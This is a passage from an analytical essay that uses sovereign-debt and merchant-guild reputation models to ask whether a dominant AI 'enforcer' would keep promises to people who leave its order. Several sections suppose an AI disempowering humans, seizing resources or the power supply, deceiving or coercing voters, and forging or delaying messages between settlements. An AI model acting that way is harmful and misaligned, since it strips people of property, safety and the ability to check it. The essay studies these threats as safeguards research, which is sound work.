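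Bulow and Rogoff also assume that everyone can see the shocks that hit the country and the payments it makes. If investors can't see how much a country has invested, a default might lead them to suspect that it is poorer than it looks, and they would charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff conjectured that their result would mostly hold in this case, but said the question needed more research. An enforcer that relies on its own stores would not have to worry about what insurers suspected.

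The theorem as stated doesn't apply to the enforcer, because the enforcer is neither small nor surrounded by competing investors. But the proof uses those assumptions only to show that a defaulter can replace its lenders, and an enforcer that can store, produce and insure for itself can already do that. Anything it gets from others and can't replace still gives it a reason to keep its promise.

### What would make the leavers hard to replace

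Bulow and Rogoff say the essence of their result is that there are "no gains for the country in dealing with any specific lender". They allow that keeping its existing lenders might be cheaper for a country than finding new ones. Reputation could then support debt only up to the real cost of switching, which they think is small compared with most poor countries' debts.

The leavers can apply the same limit to their own case. Suppose that robbing them would force the enforcer to spend 12 on replacing what they supplied. At 5% interest, a permanent loss of 0.6 a year, starting next year, is equivalent. Reputation then protects their property only if the enforcer would gain no more than 12 by seizing it. If their mines and power plants are worth 100 to the enforcer, reputation won't make it keep its promise.

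Something counts as a special gain only if it is hard for the enforcer to make, store, buy from somebody else or take by force. Metal meets almost none of these conditions. Honest reports from distant settlements meet them better, since threats may produce false reports.

Independent judgement might be better still. The enforcer could run a thousand copies of itself to check a decision, but if all of them share a mistaken assumption, none will catch the mistake. People who think differently might catch it. The enforcer could consult such people inside its own order, but they might be afraid to contradict it, and people who had just watched it rob their neighbours would be more afraid. Leaving people alone would therefore bring a real gain, provided the enforcer's objectives gave it a reason to want its mistakes corrected. It is hard to say how much the enforcer would give up for that gain.

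Replacing the leavers can also become easier over time. Any prudent ruler would keep emergency stocks, train its own crews and build spare instruments in case supplies from distant settlements stopped. The leavers couldn't infer from these preparations that the enforcer was planning a seizure. But each one would reduce what the enforcer stood to lose from a seizure, whether or not it intended that.

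## Conditions under which the loss of partners still hurts

In Bulow and Rogoff's theorem, a defaulter loses nothing because it can get elsewhere whatever its lenders provided. Several economists have changed one of the theorem's assumptions so that the defaulter does lose something or its lenders recover their money anyway. None of their arguments relies on sanctions, which makes them promising for people who face a ruler without peers. But they all concern borrowers who can only refuse to pay, whereas the enforcer can also take what others have.

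### When nobody can make a binding promise

In the theorem, courts make investors honour their contracts with a defaulter, but Kletzer and Wright's model has no courts. It has one borrower whose income fluctuates and one or more lenders who have steady incomes and don't mind risk. The good they trade can't be stored, everyone sees what everyone else earns and pays, and nobody can take anything by force. Every payment is therefore voluntary, including a lender's payment to the borrower.

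The harshest punishment either side can impose is to stop paying permanently. Kletzer and Wright argue that this threat isn't credible, because both sides would gain by starting again. They instead propose a moratorium that is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not all prefer to call it off once it is due. A borrower that misses a payment receives nothing more until it makes a payment that gives the lender the whole gain from resuming the relationship. This leaves the borrower no better off than in permanent autarky, and the lender has no reason to relent because it collects the gain.

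Take the country whose income alternates between 1.2 and 0.8, and suppose both sides have a discount factor of δ = 0.95. On competitive terms the lender pays it 0.195 in each bad period and receives 0.205 in each good one, so the country always consumes 0.995. Now suppose the country keeps the 0.205 it owes in a good period. In the next bad period the lender pays nothing and the country consumes 0.8. In the good period after that, it can restart the relationship on worse terms, paying 0.215 in good periods and receiving 0.185 in bad ones. It then consumes 0.985 in every period. At that point, this is worth exactly as much to the country as living on its own income. The lender gains an extra 0.01 a period, which has a present value of about 0.2. The one-period moratorium therefore deters default as strongly as a permanent ban would.

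The borrower still has to be fairly patient. Kletzer and Wright give an example in which income varies by 4%, the Latin American average in the 1980s. If the borrower strongly dislikes risk, lending can partially smooth its consumption when its discount factor, δ, is above 0.92, and completely smooth it when δ is at least 0.96.

A defaulter might try to escape the moratorium by finding a new lender. Kletzer and Wright argue that the borrower will then "cheat the cheater". Suppose a new lender gives the defaulter 0.195 in a bad period and expects 0.205 back. When that repayment comes due, the original lender offers to resume the old relationship for only 0.15. The borrower saves 0.055, the original lender gains 0.15 and the new lender gets nothing. Prospective lenders can foresee this, so they have no reason to make the loan. The defaulter cannot open a savings account either, because a banker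 would keep its deposit. Other lenders only need to know that the original relationship exists, so Kletzer and Wright see a written debt contract mainly as a public notice. They cite the Maghribi traders of the late medieval period as having punished cheats this way.

Their account also fits the partial defaults and resumed borrowing that Grossman and Van Huyck described. Kletzer and Wright add that foreign lenders still earned average returns that compared well with those on government debt at home.

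For people facing the enforcer, a moratorium has an advantage over the trigger strategy because it allows compensation. With b = 5 and δ = 0.96, resuming good relations one period after a seizure would be worth 125 to the enforcer, so the leavers could demand almost that much before dealing with it again. Discounted to the time of the seizure, 125 is worth 120, which is more than the 100 the enforcer gained in the earlier example.

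But most of what the leavers own or produce can be stored, so the enforcer can use a warehouse as a defaulting country uses a trustworthy banker. Cheating the cheater also works only if the victim still has something to offer. A bank that has lost one loan usually has money for another, while leavers who have lost their mines may have nothing left to draw the enforcer away from a new supplier.

### Lenders who act together

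The economist Mark Wright replied to Bulow and Rogoff by supposing that lenders tacitly act together. This works only if a lender loses something by helping a defaulter. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, competition leaves lenders without profits, so they have nothing to lose.

Suppose instead that ten banks share profitable loans and each earns 2 a year. At δ = 0.95, the profits from later years are worth 38 to each bank. If the other nine would exclude any bank that took a defaulter's deposits, no bank would accept them for a gain of less than 38. Lenders have a motive to organise themselves like this because defaults appear to be very costly for creditors as well as for the defaulting country (Wright 2004, *New Empirical Results on Default*).

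Settlements that gain more from one another than from the enforcer could jointly refuse to trade with it after it robs one of them, much as lenders can jointly refuse a defaulter. This would make it harder for the enforcer to replace the supplier it had robbed. But groups acting this way can only withhold what they themselves provide. They can't stop a defaulter from stockpiling goods or the enforcer from building its own mine.

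### Debt that nobody ever pays off

Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt*, study a whole economy in which a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow again. They find that debt limits must be just high enough for borrowers to repay each loan with a new one. Suppose a country's income is 100 and grows by 3% a year, and the interest rate is also 3%. A debt of 10 becomes 10.3 after a year, and the country borrows 10.3 to repay it. If it does this every year, its debt stays at 10% of its income and it never makes a net payment.

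The country gains nothing by defaulting on this debt, because it can reach the same consumption by rolling the debt over. If it stays in good standing, it can pay down some of the debt in good years and borrow the money back in bad ones. After a default, it could use a savings account the same way, depositing in good years and withdrawing in bad ones.

Bulow and Rogoff's assumption of finite wealth rules out repaying old loans with new ones forever. At 5% interest, the same debt would exceed the value of everything the country could still earn after about 326 years. The arrangement also fails if there is a known last period, however low the interest rate. The last lender would not be repaid and so refuses to lend. The lender before that, who needed the last loan to be repaid, then refuses too, and so on back to the first loan.

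A very small cost of default is enough to rule out endless roll-over too. Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis (2017), in *Self-enforcing Debt Limits and Costly Default in General Equilibrium*, suppose that a defaulter also loses a fraction of its income. If the loss across the economy never shrinks towards zero, equilibrium interest rates must exceed growth rates. Otherwise even a tiny lasting loss would have an infinite present value, and borrowers could credibly promise to repay any amount. A borrower's debt limit then equals the present value of the income it would lose by defaulting. With 3% growth and 5% interest, a permanent loss of 0.1% of income supports a debt of 5.25% of current annual income.

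Endless roll-over would do little for the leavers in any case. The debtor has no reason to default because its debt costs nothing to carry, whereas an enforcer can profit by seizing a mine. Roll-over could protect claims on the enforcer itself, such as a currency that people accept because they expect others to accept it later. This would protect the leavers' money without requiring a rival power, but it would not protect their mines.

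### Savings that insure badly

Storage is a worse substitute for insurance than for a loan. Wolfgang Pesendorfer's reply, *Sovereign Debt: Forgiving and Forgetting Reconsidered*, is based on this imperfect self-insurance.

Suppose a country earns 1 in each period but has a 10% chance of a disaster that costs it 0.5. Fair insurance costs 0.05 a period and pays 0.5 whenever a disaster strikes, even if the country has only just bought the policy. If the country loses access to insurance, it can store 0.05 a period instead, but it needs ten periods without a disaster to build up 0.5. There is a 65% chance that a disaster comes first, and each disaster uses up whatever the country has stored. The country therefore has a reason to keep paying its insurers even though it could save instead.

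Large enough stores solve most of this problem, even for a ruler that has to insure itself. But it can store goods only for needs it can foresee. If a new disease attacks every crop in its order, the remedy might be a plant that only one distant settlement grows. Leavers who farm, build and do research differently could therefore protect it against dangers that stores can't cover. The enforcer could fund some of this variety itself, though it would have to guess which kinds were worth funding.

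### Selling to people the ruler will not cheat

In *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, Broner, Martin and Ventura assume that a government never makes its residents pay what they owe to foreigners. They show that the foreigners may recover their money anyway by selling their claims to other residents.

Suppose a foreigner holds a resident's bond for 100 and knows that the government won't enforce it. The foreigner will sell at any price. Another resident can buy the bond for 60 and collect 100 from the issuer, as long as the government enforces debts between residents. Other residents want the same bargain and bid the price up to 100. By the time the government decides what to enforce, its own people hold all the bonds. Cancelling them would no longer make the country richer. It would only shift money from some residents to others, which a government that cares about all of them will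 usually not want. Residents would have been better off if they had all boycotted the bonds, but each gains by buying.

Some evidence supports this. Broner and colleagues cite Michael Tomz's finding that countries with both bank loans and bonds defaulted substantially more often on the loans, which are harder to resell. They acknowledge that a more conclusive test would need data on the nationality of buyers and sellers during crises, which nobody has.

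Leavers who feared a seizure could try selling a mine to people who had stayed in the order, whose property the enforcer protects. They would have to take payment in something they could carry out of the enforcer's reach, because a balance in the enforcer's bank would be no safer than the mine. They would also lose the mine, and perhaps their home with it, so the sale would save their wealth but not their independence. It would achieve nothing if the enforcer wanted to control the site, for example to close a laboratory, rather than to take its income.

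The larger difficulty is that a singleton can easily spoil the market. If all the debtors in the model act as one, the price of their bonds falls to zero, because they won't pay for claims that they can leave unpaid. The price also falls if only some of them combine. For example, it falls to half if the residents who remain independent can afford only a quarter of the bonds at face value. An enforcer could drive the price to zero by forbidding its subjects to buy. It could also announce the seizure before anyone had time to trade, or close the market altogether.

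Selling early might solve part of this problem. In one version of the model, long-dated bonds protect lenders because residents buy them back before the government decides whether to enforce them. Similarly, the leavers could sell shares in a new mine to thousands of the enforcer's subjects, so that seizing the mine would hurt people the enforcer wants to look after. But this works only if the enforcer can't tell who owns which shares. If it can, it may take the mine, give its subjects new shares and cancel the rest.

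### Refusing to pay and being able to take

In Kletzer and Wright's model, the worst a borrower can do is keep what it already holds. The lender limits its possible loss by choosing how much to advance, and it can always live on its own income afterwards. Partners who leave a ruler that can take things by force have neither protection. The ruler's gain from a seizure, G, may include property they never entrusted to it, and if they stop dealing with the ruler, it can take what they had planned to live on.

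The threat to withhold a service is also weaker when the enforcer can force people to provide it. Suppose the leavers provide a service worth 5 a period to the enforcer and charge 2 for it. If the enforcer can't compel them, it loses 3 a period when they refuse. If it can, but forced work is half as good and guarding the workers costs 1 a period, forced labour still brings it 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Its loss from their refusal, b, therefore falls from 3 to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. With G = 30, the δ needed for restraint rises from 0.909 to 0.952.

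If forced work is 90% as good as willing work and guards cost only 0.5, coercion brings in 4 a period, more than honest dealing does. Then b is negative, and the enforcer has no reason to keep its promise, however patient it is. The enforcer's incentive depends on how much of a thing's value disappears when its owner no longer provides it willingly.

### What the leavers can still withhold

An enforcer who can measure the results of work can get much of its value by force. A guard can count tonnes of ore, but can't easily tell whether an engineer has thought hard about a design or a frightened inspector has kept quiet about a crack. The need for careful work is therefore a more reliable restraint on a power than the need for heavy work, unless machines do the careful work better.

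When partners contribute by investing, those who leave can withhold only what they have not yet built. Suppose a mine yields 10 a year as long as the partners maintain it, and the enforcer gets 4 of that through trade. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, permanent trade is worth 80 to the enforcer. If it seizes the mine but can't maintain it, and output falls by 10% a year, the mine is worth only 69. If output falls by 5% a year, the mine is worth 103, so seizure is better than trade. Durable property is therefore the most exposed to seizure. An enforcer that could maintain the mine itself at little cost would get nearly 200 from it.

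Owners can also make some property less profitable to seize if they are able to destroy it. If they could flood a mine before the enforcer arrived, and it expected to salvage only 40 of the 100 it hoped for, the required δ would fall from 0.952 to 0.889 when b is 5. The threat is believable if the owners would lose the mine anyway, but less so if the enforcer can inflict a worse loss on anyone who floods it.

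The enforcer can copy knowledge without using force. Once the leavers have told it a formula, they can't withhold that formula again, so each discovery they share leaves them with less to bargain with. They might sell a medicine and keep the recipe secret, but a capable chemist may work out the recipe from a sample. Threats work well for extracting secrets that the enforcer can check at once, such as a password or the location of a stockpile, but badly for getting a warning that it doesn't know to ask for.

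The enforcer can't get people's free agreement by force, though it may not want that agreement. Suppose the founding terms allowed the enforcer to claim new territory only if the people living nearby freely agreed, and the enforcer was built to care about this condition. If they refused, it would lack something it wanted and couldn't seize. But if it cared only about the recorded vote, it could threaten or deceive the voters, or settle the area with enough people who would vote yes.

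## Damage to the ruler's other relationships

The leavers may be few, and the enforcer may have little need for what they can withhold. But most people in its order never leave, and it deals with them every day. If robbing the leavers also made those who stayed stop cooperating willingly, the enforcer would have much more to lose.

Cole and Kehoe made this argument in reply to Bulow and Rogoff. They call a model that covers only a country's debt a partial reputation model, and one that covers all its relationships a general reputation model. In a general model, cheating in one relationship can change how people behave in another, which Cole and Kehoe call spillover. For example, if a government defaults on foreign bankers, an oil company might break off talks about a drilling lease.

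### Bankers and workers

As before, Cole and Kehoe's government borrows one unit for its project and can save with the Swiss bankers, so it would default if it dealt only with them. Now it has a second project, which runs in every period and employs N workers. Each worker produces A units and could earn ω elsewhere, so the government has to offer a wage of ω. It pays only after the work is done, so the workers have to trust it. The bankers and workers follow the rule that if the government cheats either group, nobody will lend to it or work for it again.

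A government that cheats one group loses both, so it might as well cheat both at once. It then keeps the wage bill, ωN, and the repayment on its one-unit loan, ρ, which equals 1/δ. Losing the bankers costs it nothing. But from the next period on it loses the surplus that the workers produced, (A − ω)N. It therefore keeps its promises if

ρ + ωN ≤ δ(A − ω)N/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, A = 1.5 and one worker, the outcome depends on the wage:

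| Wage ω | Gain from cheating | Value of the surplus lost | Largest safe loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.11 | 4.50 | 3.15 |
| 1.20 | 2.31 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| 1.30 | 2.41 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.35 | 2.46 | 1.35 | 0 |

At a wage of 1, the government repays. At 1.3, it defaults on the full loan, although the loan is unchanged, because the workers now bring the government too little surplus. The bankers could still safely lend 0.45 at that wage. At 1.35, keeping the government honest with its workers takes the whole surplus, so none is left to protect a loan.

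More workers make the loan safer. At a wage of 1.3, one worker is too few to protect a loan of one unit, but three are enough. This is encouraging for a small group of leavers, since the people who stay could greatly outnumber them.

To apply this to the enforcer, let B be the benefit it gets each period from people who stay, and s the share of B that it would lose by robbing the leavers. The condition for restraint becomes

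G ≤ (b + sB)δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose G = 100, δ = 0.95 and the leavers themselves provide a benefit b of only 1. Without spillover, the enforcer would keep its promise only if it could gain at most 19 by breaking it. If B is 50, the promise holds as long as the enforcer would lose at least about 8.5% of B after a seizure.

The workers in the model refuse to work for a government that has cheated the bankers because they expect it to cheat them too. They lose nothing by refusing, since they can earn ω elsewhere. But an enforcer that runs most of the economy may be the only employer. Most of its subjects couldn't afford to stop working for it, though they might work less carefully or hide some of what they own. Any AI subordinates it relies on might hold back in similar ways, if they are able to.

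### Benefits that last

Spillover protects a promise only if it reaches a relationship the ruler values. Suppose a government borrows from two groups of bankers, and both will cut it off if it cheats either. It defaults on both, because it escapes twice as much debt and the credit it loses is still worth nothing to it.

Cole and Kehoe therefore distinguish between enduring and transient benefits. A relationship has enduring benefits if the discounted value of behaving well from any date onward never goes to zero. The labour project qualifies because it yields the same surplus in every period. Benefits are transient if the remaining value eventually shrinks to zero. Their examples include protecting a fixed stock of intellectual property and building a single space station. A shared oil field may also be transient, depending on the technology.

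A government that is halfway through building a space station with partners has some reason to repay its loans. Once the station is finished, it has nothing left to lose and will default on whatever it still owes. Bankers who foresee this won't have money outstanding at that point, and their refusal to lend then rules out each earlier loan, back to the first, as happens whenever lenders know which loan will be the last. Cole and Kehoe find that if all the benefits are transient, no lending survives, even with full spillover.

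Some of the most valuable things people could give an AI enforcer are like the space station. A population that hands over its weapons makes an enormous concession, but can do so only once.

Everyday compliance has a better chance of lasting. People who believe that the ruler keeps its word may register their property, report crimes and pay their taxes without much supervision. They must do so again each year, and their children will later face the same choice. If willing compliance cut policing costs from 5 a period to 2, it would save the ruler 3 in every period for as long as there were people to govern. But cheap enough surveillance would bring that saving close to zero.

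### Separate reputations

Even if the benefits last, there may be no spillover. Cole and Kehoe's game also has equilibria in which workers respond only to whether their wages are paid and bankers only to whether their loans are repaid. The government then pays its workers, and nobody lends to it. In another version of the game, which has a fixed end and a slight chance that the government is honest, spillover must occur.

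They suggest their idea could explain why countries keep treaties that have become burdensome. The United States might honour such a fishing treaty with Canada because breaking it would damage Canada's trust on other matters, and perhaps even Japan's trust in a defence pact.

Some political scientists doubt the kind of spillover seen in the Japanese case. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argued that reputation has weaker and more complicated effects on treaty compliance than most theorists believed. They wrote that reputation had become the "linchpin" of the leading theory of cooperation without a central enforcer.

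Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to trust it less only on agreements that it values no more than the broken one and whose costs rise and fall for similar reasons. All but the newest states therefore have several reputations. On this view, if the United States broke a fishing treaty, Japan would have little reason to doubt their alliance, because fish stocks don't affect the cost of defending Japan and the United States probably values the alliance more than the treaty.

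In *World Out of Balance* (2008), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth applied this reasoning to the United States as the sole superpower. They argued that it could disregard some international institutions without losing the cooperation it wanted in others. A sole superpower is the nearest modern equivalent to a ruler without peers, though it still has to deal with other states.

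If the same holds for the enforcer, concern for its reputation would do little to protect the leavers. It may gain little from them and a great deal from the people who stay, so those who stay would learn little about their own prospects from seeing the leavers robbed. If the enforcer took the mines because it was short of metal, subjects who owned no metal would have even less reason to worry.

The risk of alarming other groups may also shrink as the enforcer ages. A new enforcer has no separate track records with different groups, so seizing the leavers' property might alarm everyone, but the leavers own little worth taking. By the time they are rich, the enforcer may have treated its own subjects well for decades, and those subjects can tell themselves that the leavers were a special case.

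One reply is that some breaches reveal more than others. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that breaks a security commitment suffers more than exclusion from future treaties, because the breach signals a threatening lack of restraint. Seizing people's mines and homes is more like breaking a security commitment than exceeding a fishing quota. It shows how the enforcer acts when it wants something and nobody can stop it, and nobody can stop it from robbing its subjects either. So even by Downs and Jones's standard, the temptation to break the two promises has a common source.

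An AI enforcer may also be more of a single actor than a state is. A state's fisheries and defence ministries have different staff and aims, and elections replace the people in charge of both. If one system with stable objectives makes all the decisions, each decision is better evidence about the others. But if its objectives give it a reason to treat subjects and leavers differently, such a system could consistently protect subjects and rob leavers.

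Some spillover therefore seems likely, though not the complete spillover in Cole and Kehoe's example. The founding terms could encourage spillover by protecting the leavers' mines and the subjects' houses in the same clause. Subjects would then find it harder to dismiss a seizure of the mines as somebody else's problem.

### Conflict and trade with AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what could keep people and AI systems from attacking each other. They mostly consider AI systems that humans can't reliably control but that could still lose a war, so these systems are much weaker than the enforcer.

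They begin with a conflict that the two sides face only once. For humans, an attack can mean deleting an AI system or retraining it to have different goals. For an AI system, it means disempowering humans. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

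Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would solve this. Humans would lose what the AI systems gained from these protections, so the AI systems would expect humans to withdraw the protections once they became burdensome. The enforcer's promise has the same weakness, with the roles reversed, if the enforcer gets nothing from the leavers in return.

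Trade is different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI system could invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their repeated game, each side gains 3 units from every exchange. A successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 units but ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000 units, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side gains more by keeping the peace.

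This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that is too optimistic. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1−δ). At δ = 0.99 that is 300, and the value reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Frequent trade could meet this requirement. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, 86 exchanges a year would be enough. The result depends on how much the parties still expect to gain each year, however long they have already been trading.

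Salib and Goldstein rely on law as well as reputation because reputation alone may not support trade on the necessary scale. In Daniel Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot in ordinary commerce but says that it builds on law. Communities that rely on reputation alone tend to be small, and their members deal with one another repeatedly. Strangers making large deals need more security than reputation provides. An AI system without legal rights would have no recourse if its owner emptied its account.

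A court could enforce a trade of a vaccine for computing time, but not a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because the court might not survive a breach. Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be peaceful if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights early would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

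The courts would be less useful to the leavers because the enforcer runs them. They could stop one settlement from cheating another but couldn't compel the enforcer to return a mine it had seized. A public legal definition of seizure might still help people agree on when the enforcer had broken its word. Those who stayed would then be more likely to respond together, which would raise s.

### Trading with someone who could simply take

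Salib and Goldstein's case for peace also depends on how much a war would destroy. They imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side was equally likely to win. Each side could expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. If an enforcer were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the enforcer could expect to end up with 99%. The threat of damage would then secure at most 1% for the leavers, and anything more would depend on the benefits they provided.

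Salib gives a real example of restraint by a much stronger power. He says the United States buys Guatemalan coffee even though no meaningful military barrier stops it from seizing Guatemala's natural resources. Seizure would still have drawbacks for the United States, and both countries expect the trade to continue.

The example shows that a strong power may prefer trade even when it has little to fear from the other side. But trade with Guatemalans brings a lasting benefit because they have to grow the coffee again every year, and other countries would see a seizure and might respond. A singleton faces no other countries, and it may own machines that can grow coffee.

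### When machines can do the work

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system could be better than people at every task and still gain by hiring them. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. If it uses its chips to steer a repair robot, it finds fewer primes. A human mechanic doesn't need those chips, so the system gains by paying the mechanic to do the repairs. It gains more from this arrangement as it gets better at finding primes.

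This fails if the system is short of something that people also need. If energy is scarce and the system can do the repair with less of it than the mechanic uses, keeping the mechanic alive wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a more powerful system would instead end the shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. But a system that could do that might also be able to make chips cheaply, in which case it would give up much less by doing its own repairs.

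Filan raises two further problems, and Salib grants that both are possible. Wages might fall below what people need to live on. Explaining a job to a person might also be so hard that the AI system would rather do it itself.

Under Cole and Kehoe's condition, the less a ruler pays its workers, the more it loses when they refuse to work. If the wage in the earlier example were 0.5, the government would gain 1.61 by cheating and lose a surplus worth 9. The awkward result is that the promise is safest when the workers are poorest, provided they can survive on what they earn.

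The condition also assumes that the project stops if the workers leave. Suppose instead that machines could do each worker's job at a cost of m. If people refused to work, the government would lose only m − ω per worker, the amount it had saved by paying a wage of ω instead of using machines. With δ = 0.9 and ω = 1, the risk of losing that saving protects the full loan only if m is at least 1.23.

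At m = 1.2, people are still a sixth cheaper than machines, so the government has good reason to hire them. But their cheaper labour is worth only 1.8 to it over the long run, while cheating brings in 2.11, so it defaults. Once m falls below 1.11, it won't pay their wages either. People can therefore lose their protection well before they become useless. Even if comparative advantage means that the enforcer always has some work for them, that work may be worth less than the leavers' mines.

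Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving at certain tasks that people still do better. If enforced, such a law would preserve the gains from trade. But nobody can enforce it against a singleton, so the singleton's designers would have to make it want to obey. If they could do that reliably, they could presumably also make it want to leave people's property alone.

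They also speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people perform certain tasks. The enforcer might want human judges to settle disputes between humans, for example, even if a machine would judge better. Cheaper machines would not weaken this preference, so the benefit could last as long as people did. But it would protect the leavers only if the enforcer wanted willing judges and a seizure would make them less willing to serve.

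## Who would notice a seizure, and who could respond

Because most people leave only once, the enforcer loses little by robbing them unless others hear of it and respond. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that a person's reputation within a group can keep that person honest with each member, even when any two members rarely meet. For the enforcer, the group might include other people who leave, its own subordinates and any other powers that exist, perhaps even some the enforcer has never met.

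### Robbing merchants one at a time

Medieval merchants abroad were in a similar position to the leavers. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants then beat the Flemings and took their money and goods. King Edward I complained in 1283 that poor protection was keeping many foreign merchants away. But a ruler who had attracted merchants by promising safety could then gain by robbing them or by not paying for their protection.

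Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds emerged because they made such promises believable. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, presents the model and its history.

Suppose x merchants visit a city each period and their trade is worth f(x). The city taxes this trade at a rate τ and spends a share c of its value on protecting the merchants. Each extra merchant adds less than the one before, until at some number x* another merchant would add nothing. At that point the city loses almost nothing if one merchant stays away.

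Now suppose the city stops protecting a small fraction ε of the merchants. It saves εcf(x*) at once. If only the victims stay away afterwards, the present value of the tax revenue it loses, after costs, is

(τ − c)[f(x*) − f((1 − ε)x*)]δ/(1 − δ).

Because f is flat at its peak, halving ε halves the saving but cuts the loss to about a quarter. So some group is always small enough to be worth cheating, however patient the city is. This holds even if each victim's friends also stay away, as long as they are few compared with all the merchants.

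A guild changes the calculation by telling every merchant about the abuse and calling for an embargo. If they all stay away, the city loses its whole net revenue, so it has reason to protect everyone when

c ≤ (τ − c)δ/(1 − δ).

With a tax of 10% and protection costs of 5%, this requires a δ of only one half. The city now compares what it saves on a merchant with what the average merchant brings in, rather than with what the last merchant adds.

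### How a safe promise can fail one settlement at a time

The leavers could face the same problem even when the enforcer would lose by robbing all of them. Suppose there are 100 settlements, each with property worth 0.9 to the enforcer. When x of them deal with it willingly, it gets a benefit of x(200 − x)/2000 per period. All 100 together provide 5, and 99 provide only 0.0005 less. With δ = 0.95, and assuming that only the victims stop dealing with the enforcer, its choices look like this:

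| Settlements robbed | Gain from the seizures | Present value of the benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 5.9 |
| 47 | 42.3 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 95.0 |

The promise to the leavers as a whole passes the test from the start of the report, since 90 is less than 95. But the enforcer does best by robbing 47 settlements and sparing the other 53.

Word of mouth may help settlements less than it helped merchants. If the victim's neighbours also stop trading and can put their property out of reach, ten settlements, including the victim, are enough to deter a single seizure. Merchants could do this by staying at home with their goods, but a settlement that stops trading leaves its mine within the enforcer's reach, and the enforcer no longer has any trade with that settlement to lose by taking it. If the enforcer can seize the mines of settlements that stop trading, about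 90 of the 100 would have to stop together to deter it.

The settlements in this example are so exposed because they can replace one another. If each supplied something different, so that the enforcer would lose a full 0.05 per period by losing any of them, that loss would be worth 0.95 to it. Each settlement would then be safe without a guild, even if no one else heard what had happened to it.

### Why boycotts leak

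In the simplest version of the guild model, merchants respect an embargo because they expect the city to cheat anyone who breaks it. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* calls this expectation implausible, because each remaining merchant is more valuable to a city that has lost most of its trade. The city therefore has good reason to treat those merchants well, so they can believe its promises and may get unusually good terms.

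Bruges tried to exploit this. In 1280 most of its foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg to protest their treatment, and returned after two years of negotiation. Bruges then respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose local organisation posed little threat because it could not discipline merchants in their home towns. In 1284, however, German towns shut Bremen's merchants out of their trading posts abroad for refusing to join an embargo on Norway. Once the towns could punish one another, the Germans embargoed Bruges from 1307 to 1309, and this time the city kept its word. When they imposed another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne turned them down.

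The enforcer could make the same kind of offer. In the example, it has its own reason to protect up to 53 settlements, because up to that number each is worth more to it as a partner than as loot. Suppose it robs one settlement and the rest call a boycott. It can privately promise safety to the first 53 that resume trade, then rob the 46 that hold out. It ends up where it would have been without a boycott. Each settlement can foresee this, so each would want to be among the first to give in.

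Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the guilds' strategies and found that guilds did not need to punish their own members, although they did need to be able to restrict membership. A limit on numbers would help the leavers too, since each of 53 settlements would be worth sparing. But the founding terms let anyone leave, so each new group of leavers makes the earlier ones slightly easier to replace.

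### When the enforcer carries the messages

Guilds were based outside the territory of the rulers they dealt with. When the ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, Genoa banned trade with his city. Three years later, a Genoese merchant who had fallen ill on the way to China took a short cut home through Tabriz. Genoa's board of overseas trade heard about it and required his father to explain, then accepted that illness had forced him to take that route and that he had carried no merchandise. Genoa could therefore watch for breaches of its embargo more than a thousand miles away, and the ruler of Tabriz couldn't prevent it.

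The leavers may have no such city. If the enforcer runs the relays between settlements, it can delay or change their messages, or seize a mine, remove its owners and keep sending friendly messages in their name. It could also report a seizure that never happened, so that people learn to ignore the next alarm. This would be worse for the leavers than losing contact, because they couldn't tell how much of what they heard was true.

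Regular in-person visits would help, as would codes the settlements had agreed on before the enforcer could listen. The leavers could also treat any long, unexplained silence as a seizure. This would give the enforcer a reason to keep communications working, but accidents would sometimes set off the punishment. If there is a 2% chance of an accidental silence in each period, and the leavers respond by ending all dealings for good, the effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.931. A benefit of 5 per period is then worth only about 67 to the enforcer, down from 95, so it protects less property. Suspending dealings until somebody had gone to look would do less harm.

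Those who would leave would also need to agree on what counts as a seizure. Medieval merchants often disagreed about whether a ruler had broken his word. In 1360 the German towns got Bruges to set out their privileges in enough detail to prevent one-sided readings.

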